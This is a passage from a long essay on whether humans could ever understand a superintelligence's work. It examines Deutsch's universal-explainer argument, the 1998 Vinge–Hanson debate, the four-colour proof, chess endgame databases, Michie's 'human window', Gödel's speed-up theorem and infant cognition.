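The comparison with numerals also has a weakness. In a LessWrong debate started by the user DragonGod, a commenter points out that a system that is universal for whole numbers can't necessarily write fractions or complex numbers, and nobody knows what a system for every kind of number would look like. Deutsch could reply that mathematicians invented fractions and complex numbers when they needed them, and extended the old notation to write them. That history supports him better than the numerals do, but it can't include any kind of number that people were unable to think of.

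### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch's best-known argument comes from computer science. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, if someone gave it a description of the other machine and enough memory and time. For the same reason, a modern phone can run games written for a 1980s console. Deutsch applies this to minds:

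1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer that has a certain basic set of operations can emulate the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains have such a set. (With pencil and paper, a person can work through any program one step at a time.)
4. So human brains can carry out any thinking that a machine can, within the limits of their speed and memory.
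5. Technology can remove those limits, because people can use whatever makes a machine faster to speed up their own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with the conclusion. As Deutsch describes his view, people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, so extraterrestrials might have brains suited to understanding something beyond quantum mechanics. In this view, extra memory would not help people catch up, because they would lack the right kind of hardware. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain is itself a computer, which exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. If someone were born without the part that people need to feel love, a device that computed the same signals could take its place, and the person could then feel love.

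This reply concedes, though, that if a person needs a new brain part to form a concept, no teacher could have given them the concept before the operation. Deutsch guesses that someone could put a fully human intellect into an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, the argument from hardware applies to apes as well as people, so it can't explain why only people understand skyscrapers. The difference must lie in the software, by which Deutsch means the ideas and ways of thinking that a brain runs.

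Deutsch says he has no proof of his claim about software. Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because his view is philosophical, but that every particular claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. Anyone could make such a claim about anything, just as anyone could claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. A claim worth taking seriously needs an argument for why the problem is insoluble. Mathematicians have such arguments, which show that many statements are undecidable. But Deutsch thinks even these would not prevent people from understanding the laws of physics. If a law contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could still write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they would still understand the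 law.

He put the conclusion more briefly to the journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The words "worth understanding" make this a little too easy to defend, since one could always decide that a permanent mystery was not worth understanding. His claim about hardware is plausible but not enough to support the conclusion, and his claim about software is a reasonable default assumption. Nobody has shown whether people lack some concept that a superintelligence would need.

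### The goldfish and the 1998 symposium

In Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge says the singularity would be unknowable in a different way from earlier changes in technology. He liked to illustrate the difference by saying that someone could explain the modern world to Mark Twain but not to a goldfish, and that people would be in the goldfish's position.

The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about this in 1998. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

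Hanson thought the goldfish was a bad comparison. In a comment that the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends much more on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds than on the size of the gap between them. People can think abstractly, and they have learned a lot about minds from computer science, psychology and the study of animals, including kinds of minds that don't exist yet.

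He had made a related point that July in a post to the same list, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998). He wrote that existing concepts already let people imagine a wide range of possible minds. To believe in an incomprehensible superintelligence, one has to think that minds outside this range will start to appear before the world has produced many of those within it, and that they will be the important ones. Hanson thought it more likely that predictions would gradually become less clear, as they usually do. Given enough people and time, he expected humans to be able to understand "just about anything important", though he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had seduced him.

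Hanson's argument explains why the goldfish is not a fair comparison for people, but it is less helpful for judging whether people could understand a particular product. Someone can know what kinds of computer programs there are, and what each is good for, without being able to follow a given program of ten million lines.

Bostrom, who also took part, objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that people *cannot* know more than the little they already know about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not foresee the effects of anything they did. Bostrom accepted that people might be unable to grasp what it would be like to live in such a world. For example, if superhuman minds had far more intense pleasures than people do, nobody today could know how those felt. In this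 one respect people might be like goldfish, but they could still usefully predict much of what the new minds would do.

In earlier conversations, most of Vinge's critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. He was surprised that the commentators mostly accepted that possibility and instead doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He repeated it in a mailing-list post that September, *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998). This claim is much weaker than the goldfish comparison, since something can be much harder to understand than a steam engine and still be understandable.

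Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported the stronger claim, but he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible, partly because the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, fed by an enormous amount of unconscious processing. It would be easier to talk to, but perhaps not easier to learn from, because people often can't say where their own best ideas came from, and it might have the same trouble with nearly everything it made.

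### Steps from zero to one

Vinding's essay gives a historical reason to think that nobody will repeat the leap from chimpanzees to people. He argues that the leap consisted of two steps from nothing to something.

The first step was symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas, pass them on and improve them. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people have a physics that predicts the motions of the planets so accurately that a better theory could improve the predictions only slightly. Likewise, biologists can keep refining the theory of evolution, but they can go from having no such theory to having one only once. The other step was cumulative technology. Some animals make simple tools, but only people keep improving on the tools of their ancestors. People have gone from using no energy beyond what they digest to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and from having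 no memory outside their heads to having libraries and hard disks. A superintelligence could expand these abilities, but it could not repeat the change from lacking them to having them.

Vinding adds that both steps happened mostly through culture. Early humans presumably had about the same ability to learn mathematics as people do now, but nobody could teach them any. If so, much of the difference that Urban attributes to individual brains in his staircase came from people learning from one another.

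The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, applies this view to the far future. He imagines that our descendants surround the Sun with computing machinery and turn the whole solar system into one information processor. Naam says he can already calculate how much computing it could do in the Sun's lifetime. The speed of light would delay messages between one such system and another. Because resources would be finite, game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside each system would compete, and that some would become parasites. Humans who lived before symbolic reasoning could not have made comparable predictions about life today. Naam concludes that if human history has had a singularity, it was the arrival of symbolic reasoning.

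This is a good argument against the claim that people can't imagine a superintelligence's products even in outline. It is a weaker argument against the claim that people couldn't understand them, because someone can know the maximum number of calculations a machine can perform without knowing what it is calculating.

Vinding also uses chess to argue against the idea that all people are bunched together on a scale of intelligence. On one version of that scale, rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI might score many hundreds more. Chess has a scale that predicts results, the Elo rating. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

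| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest human rating | 2882 |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | about 3600 |

By Vinding's 2020 figures, Carlsen is rated about 2,580 points above a beginner and only about 720 below perfect play. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6% against a perfect machine, and a beginner would get about one point from every three million games against Carlsen. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, and their computing power grew about a million times over that period.

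The figures show that people can differ enormously in a skill, but not that the best people are close to the limit of intelligence in general. Chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly, and near it most games end in draws, which narrows the gaps between ratings. No one knows of a similar ceiling for engineering or science. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game and offers it only as one example.

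A commenter in DragonGod's debate asks which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived. The question fails if taken literally, because a chimpanzee that could make the argument would already have symbolic language. But it is fair to ask how anyone could recognise a new step from zero to one in advance, since nobody could have predicted what language would make possible before it existed.

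### Extending the mind

Vinding's libraries and hard disks are also the basis of a reply to cognitive closure, the idea that human brains can't form certain concepts. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis direct this reply at the "mysterians", who include McGinn. In *The end of science?* (2020), they object that talk of mysteries confuses several kinds of limit. An earlier version of their article, *The end of inquiry?*, distinguishes *representational access*, the ability to represent some part of the world at all, from *intuitive understanding*. Physicists can represent a particle's quantum state with an equation and calculate with it, though few would call it intuitive. The same distinction fits Chomsky's example of gravity, which Newton's successors could represent but not make intuitive.

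Boudry thinks the answer also depends on whether the question is about a brain alone or a brain with tools. He writes in The Conversation that people can't sense ultraviolet light, X-rays or gravitational waves, but have built instruments that detect all three. He uses the invisible part of the spectrum to show how people extended their minds' reach, whereas McGinn used it to show that things can exist beyond a mind's reach.

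Tools for thinking work in a similar way. Written notation holds more than anyone can keep in mind, computers carry out calculations too long for a person, and colleagues divide up problems and catch each other's mistakes. People can also combine these aids. A mathematician can write a program to search for a pattern, plot the results and ask a colleague to help interpret them. *The end of science?* calls this collection of aids combinatorial and open-ended, and concludes that mysterians have to show that no possible combination of them would bring people any closer to solving a supposed mystery.

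That is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims a mystery is permanent, but the argument from biology rarely meets it. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns that people often move from "our biology constrains our science" to the unwarranted conclusion that parts of the world are beyond our understanding. But the demand would be almost impossible to meet even if some mysteries were permanent, because nobody can survey every combination of tools, including tools that don't exist yet. Chomsky's reply to Deutsch, that a collection can be open-ended and still leave things out, also applies here.

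Instruments also have to produce output that people can understand. A detector helps with X-rays because it turns them into pictures or numbers. If a superintelligence used a concept that could not be translated into anything people could grasp, a better instrument would only produce more readings that nobody could interpret.

### Following the steps without understanding

The philosopher John Searle described a similar gap in 1980. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. In the same way, a person could in principle work through a superintelligence's reasoning with a pencil and enough paper, get every step right, and have no idea what it was about.

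This is a serious problem for anyone who infers universal understanding directly from universal computation. Some reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the question here is whether the *person* could understand the superintelligence. A commenter in DragonGod's debate suggests that an ant's brain may also be able to run any program, given enough memory, but that an ant is not a universal learner because its software is wrong. So Deutsch has to rely on his claim that human software can create any explanation, which Turing's result can't establish.

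### Patel's challenge

Many adults don't understand existing science. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which about 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level. These adults can't do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these adults could explain quantum computing and, if not, whether the theory of universal explainers fails.

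Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage so severe that they would need new hardware, but that this can't be true of a quarter of the population. For the rest, he said, the obstacle is software. His example was Brett Hall, a podcaster who popularises Deutsch's ideas. Hall's brain is capable of learning Mandarin, and he would like to speak it, but he will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence are in a similar position, except that they would have to learn much of a culture as well as a language. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride and fear, for instance, would first have to get used to thinking in terms of logic.

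Patel doubted that low literacy is a matter of choice, because it would be strange for so many people to choose worse test results and lower pay. These outcomes are what one would expect if those people found thinking harder. Patel added that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that the twins might share some feature of their appearance that leads adults to treat them similarly at a crucial age. Patel pointed out that nobody has identified such a feature.

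Deutsch is right that a literacy survey measures what people have learned, which may be much less than they could learn. But his answer also makes the theory very hard to test. Whenever someone fails to understand something, he can say that they didn't want to badly enough or lacked the right background, and there is no agreed point at which further failures would count against the theory. His suggestion about the twins is also easy to vary, which by his own standard makes it a poor explanation.

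A commenter in DragonGod's debate makes the same point by asking at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If the threshold is 90, it is hard to see why someone with an IQ of 80 could never learn parts of science, while someone with an IQ of 100 would only learn them faster than someone at 90. If there is no sharp threshold, the ability comes in degrees, and some minds could have more of it than any human. Deutsch avoids this problem by placing everyone without serious brain damage above the threshold, but he has not shown that they are.

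### Thoughts that nobody could miss

Another commenter asks what a person would notice if something existed that no human could grasp. They might notice nothing, because people can list the problems they have solved and the ones they are stuck on, but not the ones they have never been able to think of. The success of science is therefore weaker evidence that people are universal explainers than it seems, because it includes only problems that people were able to understand.

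Deutsch would say that this is another claim anyone could make about anything. He is right that it gives no reason to believe in such thoughts. But it does mean that people can't rule them out from their own record, and a superintelligence would provide evidence that the record can't. Unlike Mark Twain's goldfish, people would see the lesson fail. They could watch a device work, ask for an explanation, study it for years and still be unable to say why the device worked or predict what a small change would do to it.

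Even then, a failed lesson would not prove closure. Defenders of the strong view would also have to show that the lesson failed because people could not form some concept, rather than because it was too long, the teacher was poor or the pupils lacked background. Their case would be stronger if the machine could teach the same thing to a mind with a different structure but no more speed or memory than a person with a computer. Failing that, they would need a general argument that people cannot form some concept, comparable to Turing's proofs that no program can solve certain problems.

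Deutsch would have to show that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything that can be explained. That probably requires a theory of how brains produce understanding, and he says that too little is known about the brain. If people repeatedly learned to understand a superintelligence's most surprising products, that would support his view but not prove that they could understand the next one. He would also have to show that technology can give people a superintelligence's speed and memory, which Patel doubted. If it can't, people might be universal explainers and still never reach the end of some explanations.

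## The case that length and effort set the limit

A third view, between these two, is that people could understand any single step of a superintelligence's work, but in one lifetime often could not get through all the steps or keep enough of them in mind together. Someone who takes this view can agree with Deutsch that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, and still expect that no one will ever understand some of the things a superintelligence makes.

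To follow a long piece of reasoning, a reader must grasp each step, be able to read the whole, and see what each part contributes to the result. A child who can multiply could check any line of a multiplication that filled a million pages, but could never check them all. A student can agree with every line of a one-page proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Cognitive closure would prevent people from grasping the steps, while the middle view is about the other two requirements.

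A mathematician who read ten pages of difficult proof a day, three hundred days a year, would get through 150,000 pages in fifty years. Colleagues can divide a longer proof among themselves, but then nobody has read all of it, and somebody still has to see how the parts fit together.

### The four-colour proof

In 1852 Francis Guthrie suggested that four colours were enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries shared a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved him right in 1976, using a computer for a part of the proof that nobody could check by hand.

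The plan of the proof is fairly simple. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. The proof requires a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list must be *unavoidable*, which means that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. Each configuration must also be *reducible*, which means that it can't occur in the smallest five-colour map, because a smaller map would then need five colours too. If such a list exists, the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that it can't contain, so no map needs five colours.

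The barrister Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with just four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood pointed out that his argument failed for five neighbours. To repair it, Appel and Haken needed almost 1,500 configurations that were more complicated than Kempe's.

Appel and Haken showed that their list was unavoidable with a method that Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*, so a country with five neighbours gets +1 and one with seven gets −1. On the maps in question, the charges always add up to exactly 12. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country always ends up with a positive charge. Suppose each country with five neighbours sends a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. Positive charge then survives only where a country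 with five neighbours borders another with five or six, so every such map must contain one of these two pairs. Neither pair is reducible, so this rule doesn't prove that four colours are enough. Appel and Haken modified their own rules about 500 times before they had a list that worked.

Most of the computing went into showing that the configurations were reducible. The program had to consider the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each one, and every extra country in the ring made this take about four times as long. An earlier program had spent 26 hours on a single configuration with a ring of fourteen countries. The whole project took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final proof includes the reduction of 1,482 configurations. A reader could check the bookkeeping by hand in a couple of months, but checking the reductions that way was practically impossible, so the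 journal's referees ran their own program.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof, because no mathematician could survey it, meaning read it through and see that it was correct. Mathematicians accepted part of it because of a computer's result, which he thought was more like trusting an experiment. He also imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they accept theorems because "Simon says", even when he calls the proofs too long to write out. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute that followed Tymoczko's argument with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

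A superintelligence could leave people with only its word to go on, as Simon left the Martians. The four-colour proof did not, because anyone with a computer could write another program to test the reductions. Appel and Haken add that people make mistakes in long calculations, so checking the program is probably more efficient than checking the calculation by hand.

The proof is also less mysterious than Tymoczko's comparison might suggest. A mathematician can understand its plan, pick any of the 1,482 configurations and see exactly what the computer had to do, so the only obstacle is length. But many mathematicians also want a proof to give a general reason why such a list should exist, and the calculation gives none. Appel and Haken wrote that people may never know whether any proof of the theorem is "elegant, concise and completely comprehensible by a human mathematical mind". Two decades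 later, Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* reported a newer proof but still called the result "not yet fully understood".

### Working backwards from checkmate

Endgame databases in chess can produce the opposite problem, a sequence that is short enough to read but has no visible plan. Such a database covers every possible position with a small set of pieces, and gives the result of each with best play. A computer builds it backwards:

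1. It lists every position with the chosen pieces and marks those in which White has checkmated Black.
2. It marks every position from which White can move to one of these, as a win in one move.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's possible moves lead to a position that it has already marked as a win.
4. It marks every position from which White can reach one of those, as a win in two moves.
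5. It repeats the last two steps, adding a move each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. In the positions that remain, White can't force a win.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories used this method for king and queen against king and rook, which has about four million positions. The complete database for seven pieces, finished in 2018, covers about 424 trillion.

Some wins in these databases are extremely long. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which White needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture. Later work showed that the quickest forced mate from that position takes 262 moves, the longest for any six pieces. With seven pieces the longest takes 549. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. In 1988 the international federation raised this limit to 75 for several endings because databases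 had shown that fifty moves were not always enough, but it went back to fifty in 1992.

Anyone who knows the rules can play through the 262 moves in an afternoon. For most of that time the pieces seem to wander around the board, and even a grandmaster can't say what a typical move achieves. The full reason for each move is the record of the computer's search through every alternative, which is far too long for anyone to read.

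### What players learned from the databases

Chess masters normally expect to win with a queen against a rook. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to do so against Thompson's database. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes a report by the computer scientist Donald Michie that the two players then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson couldn't tell them, because the database paired positions with moves and contained nothing like an idea or a goal.

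But people could learn this ending. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that the Hungarian player Peter Leko, then fourteen, also failed against the database, worked out the method overnight and won flawlessly the next time. The masters' failure in 1977 therefore didn't show that the ending lacked a method people could understand.

Players made less progress with two bishops against a knight. In 1851 two experts described a formation that they thought would save the knight's side, but the database showed that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's leading endgame scholar, studied this ending but only partly mastered it. Partial knowledge can still be useful. *A Database as a Second* describes how Jan Timman prepared for the same ending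 from published computer analysis and beat Jonathan Speelman at the Linares tournament in 1992.

The researchers sent thirteen grandmasters a perfect 71-move win with a queen against two bishops and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten were probably awed by the problem's complexity, though they may have had other reasons for not replying, such as being busy. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes a similar test in which Garry Kasparov and four others saw two positions, twelve moves apart in the same winning line, and had to say which came first. Kasparov burst out laughing because both were equally obscure to him.

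These cases suggest that endings get gradually harder to learn as they get longer, with no point beyond which nobody can learn anything. But the cases involve only a few players and a few endings, and most of the players had only a table to learn from. Researchers have since had some success teaching grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program.

### Michie's human window

Michie responded to the Toronto match by asking what kind of program people could have learned from. At one extreme, a program can play an ending perfectly by using only the rules of chess and searching every continuation to the end. People can understand such a program, but they can't carry it out in their heads. At the other extreme, a program can play just as perfectly by looking up each move in a giant table. People could do that too, with a book like a telephone directory, but the entries would mean nothing to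 them. Programs between these extremes use rules and intermediate goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie called the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out the *human window*. He wanted programmers to find out whether a given task had such a window and, if it did, to keep their programs inside it.

He had practical reasons for this. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors. The operators couldn't make sense of how the computer ran the line, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

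Van Emden and Vellino give a reason based on efficiency to expect understandable programs. Pure search takes an enormous amount of calculation and a complete table takes an enormous amount of memory, so the most efficient program is usually somewhere in between, using rules and goals to save both. A complete table isn't even possible for full chess, which has about 10^50 legal positions. A superintelligence would also have finite memory and speed, so it would presumably need concepts too. But it would have far more memory and speed than a person, and its most efficient method might use thousands of rules where a person could manage twenty. The argument makes it likely that a superintelligence's work would have some structure, but not that the structure would fit inside the human window.

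Machines can sometimes find rules that an expert failed to find but can read and use. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a program that derived rules for identifying nineteen soybean diseases from 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, the program's rules were more than 99% accurate, while rules supplied by the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were 83% accurate. Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

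By 1988 Michie's group hoped to do the same for what they called ultra-complex domains, problems where experts had no effective concepts and could not construct any. One of their programs, CIGOL, received two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. It proposed a rule that was too general, which the user rejected, and then a new relation between the kings' positions, which it labelled "p39". It prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent". Michie and Hayes-Michie had deliberately started with an easy concept that every player knows. They did not show that the method would work for an ending that had defeated Roycroft.

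### Ordinary chess or an endless table?

In an online discussion, the researcher David Manheim and the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed about which of these examples a superintelligence's work would resemble. Manheim first suggested that it might be like superhuman chess, in which people can watch the games and mostly see what the program is doing. Branwen replied that much depends on the word "mostly". He considered any human understanding of a fifty-move win from an endgame database largely an illusion. He called such wins brute facts, meaning that they follow from the whole tree of possible games and have no small, self-contained explanation, unlike a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. He compared them to the billionth digit of pi and thought that even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could probably not explain them.

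If Branwen is right, brute facts are poor evidence for the rattle argument. An adult understands the rattle and the baby doesn't, but nobody understands a brute fact. A superintelligence could calculate brute facts sooner and remember more of them, and people might come to depend on it for the results, but it wouldn't understand them any better than people do.

Manheim argued that computers play these chess endings well because they can memorise positions or look further ahead, not because they are more intelligent. There are vastly more possible viruses or tiny machines than chess endings, so if the only way to find a good design were to try them all, a superintelligence couldn't find it either. He was more worried that it might have reliable intuitions about such designs, or about how to manipulate people, that no human could share. Another participant thought people could probably understand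 even a cure for ageing if someone taught them how it worked. Manheim replied that this assumed what was in question, because the cure might look to people like a random series of actions that happened to succeed.

Branwen suggested a way to test for hidden structure. If a superintelligence composed music that sounded like static, people could check whether other programs could predict or compress it. Success would show that the music had a pattern, even if no listener could hear it, but the programs might also miss a pattern that was there.

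He also pointed out that chess programs run on real computers, where a player might win at once by making a few strange moves that trigger a software bug. Such a win would surprise the opponent, but it would not be a brute fact, since a programmer could probably explain the bug in a page or two.

It is also hard to know whether something is a brute fact. Nobody has proved that the 262-move win has no short explanation, and the queen's win against a rook looked just as obscure in 1977. The most important cases for the rattle argument are therefore products whose explanation is short only for a mind that already knows a great deal.

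### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Mathematicians can measure exactly how much a proof's length depends on the theory it is written in. In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that some statements with extremely long proofs in one theory have short proofs in a stronger one. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Let *G* be the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols".

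Suppose *G* had such a short proof. Peano arithmetic could then also prove that the short proof exists, which contradicts *G*. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no short proof exists and *G* is true. Peano arithmetic can prove *G* by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. But any proof of *G* in Peano arithmetic, including this one, takes at least a googolplex symbols. If mathematicians add a single axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument above becomes a proof of *G* that takes only a few lines.

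In general, let *S* be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and *T* a stronger one, both with axioms that a program could list. Write *L_S*(*φ*) for the length of the shortest proof of a statement *φ* in *S*, and *L_T*(*φ*) for its length in *T*. For any function *f* that a computer can calculate, there is a statement *φ*, provable in *S*, such that

*L_S*(*φ*) > *f*(*L_T*(*φ*)).

For example, if *f*(*n*) is 10^*n*, some statement has a proof of *n* symbols in *T* but no proof of 10^*n* symbols or fewer in *S*.

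*G* is an artificial statement, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is that, for some number *n*, any sequence of *n* trees (branching diagrams) in which the *k*th has at most *k* + 10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. The shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least *A*(1000) symbols, where *A*(0) = 1 and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The values begin 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. The same statement has a short proof in a theory that also allows reasoning about sets of numbers.

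This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a superintelligence, because readers facing a proof that looks hopelessly long may just lack the right theory. Appel and Haken similarly observe that in ordinary mathematics, more powerful theories give more elegant proofs. But the construction of *G* works for any consistent theory of this kind, including a superintelligence's, so there would always be statements whose proofs in that theory were too long even for the superintelligence to write out. Gödel's theorem doesn't show that any of these statements matter for medicine or engineering.

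A short proof is useful only to someone who knows the theory and has reason to believe its axioms. People couldn't accept a superintelligence's axioms just because they made its proofs readable, since an inconsistent theory has short proofs of everything, including falsehoods. They would also have to learn the theory's concepts, which might depend on other new concepts that took years to learn. Good teaching can greatly shorten the learning, as it has for calculus, which took mathematicians generations to develop and which students can now learn in a year or two. But if a superintelligence developed theories faster than people could learn them, people would fall further behind every year, even if they could have learned any one of them.

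## Is a baby the right comparison?

A baby who can't understand a rattle will usually understand it a few years later. At six months, the age in Nimja's essay, no lesson about plastic would help. But the same child learns to talk, goes to school and becomes an adult who can tell from the seams how the rattle was made. The rattle therefore shows only that a mind can fail to understand something for a time. To show that the limit would be permanent, a defender of the argument has to say which of the baby's disadvantages an adult would share when facing a superintelligence, and why the adult would never overcome them.

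### What infants know about objects

Babies understand more about their toys than the comparison suggests. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier connected three-month-olds' ankles by ribbon to mobiles over their cots. Within minutes the babies kicked much more often, and several days later they started kicking again when they saw the mobiles. They had learned that kicking moved the mobiles, though presumably not what the ribbon did.

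In a 1991 experiment by Rachel Clifton and colleagues, babies aged six and a half months became familiar with a large toy and a small toy that made different sounds, then heard the toys in the dark. They tended to reach with both hands for the large toy and with one hand for the small one. These babies were already using noise to judge size, much as Nimja's adult guesses from a rattle's noise that there are hollow bits inside.

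Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long they look at something. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen stopped where it should have hit the box, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the impossible swing, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there and block the screen. Critics replied that babies may simply prefer the larger or more familiar movement. Babies don't usually search for a hidden toy until about eight months old.

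Despite such disputes, *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports a considerable consensus that people's everyday ideas about physics and psychology have roots in infancy. How much a baby understands depends on what counts as understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. On this view, people understand a thing better the more they can do with it, the more of its behaviour they can predict, and the more questions they can answer about what would happen if something were different. A baby who shakes a rattle to hear it therefore understands it a little, though far too little to mend or explain it.

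### When children realise that somebody made it

Nimja's baby doesn't even know that people make rattles, and children take years to learn this. According to *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, two-year-olds know some properties of artefacts but have no general concept of a tool. Three-year-olds understand that tools are "made for" a purpose and choose them accordingly. Children don't understand until about six that a designer intentionally made an object to do something, an understanding psychologists call the design stance. Deborah Kelemen and Susan Carey suggest that children may begin to develop it as early as two.

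One sign of the change is a problem that gets harder with age. In a study by Tim German and Margaret Defeyter (2000), children had to help a puppet reach a shelf, which they could do by building on top of a box. Six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of this if they had first seen the box holding things, but five-year-olds did not. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* links this kind of difficulty to a shift between the ages of five and seven, from a vague idea of what an object is for to a definite one.

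### How children acquire concepts they lacked

A child who learns that a rattle contains beads adds a fact to her existing concepts. Other learning seems to require a new concept, which is closer to what defenders of cognitive closure have in mind. Carey studied this kind of learning, called conceptual change, and Keil recounts that her 1985 book led researchers to ask whether children's concepts change the way scientists' concepts do when one theory replaces another. For example, young children often say that a small enough piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. They seem to have a single notion of heaviness where adults distinguish weight from density, so a teacher can't fix the mistake just by correcting one fact.

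Carey's most detailed example is number. She argues that infants begin with two systems. One keeps track of up to about three objects at a time, and the other compares larger quantities roughly. Neither can represent exactly seven. In her account, children get from there to whole numbers in four steps:

1. At about two, a child memorises the counting words in order, like a nursery rhyme, without knowing what most of them mean.
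2. Over the next year or so, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", by linking each word to small groups of objects. A child who has got as far as "two" will hand over two toys when asked for two, but will grab a handful when asked for five.
3. At about three and a half or four, the child notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object.
4. The child extends this to the rest of the list, and "seven" comes to mean exactly seven.

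Fodor objected to accounts like this one because, he argued, people have to guess what a concept is in order to learn it, and they can't guess right unless they already have it. Carey answers that the memorised words hold a place for the meaning until the child can fill it in. Lance Rips and other critics say that the child can't work out how to go on from three small examples, because the list might start again after ten, as the days of the week do after seven. Whoever is right about the mechanism, children end up using a concept they could not use before.

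That makes it harder to argue that adults could never acquire a concept just because they lack it now. But children learn the counting list from other people, whose ancestors took a long time to develop it. To learn a superintelligence's concepts, people would need somebody to supply the symbols and a series of manageable steps, and some concepts may have no such series.

### Capacity, language and inherited knowledge

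An adult has a mature brain, a language and much knowledge inherited from other people. A baby has none of these, so we can't tell from the rattle example which of the three the adult's understanding depends on. Other cases separate the three better.

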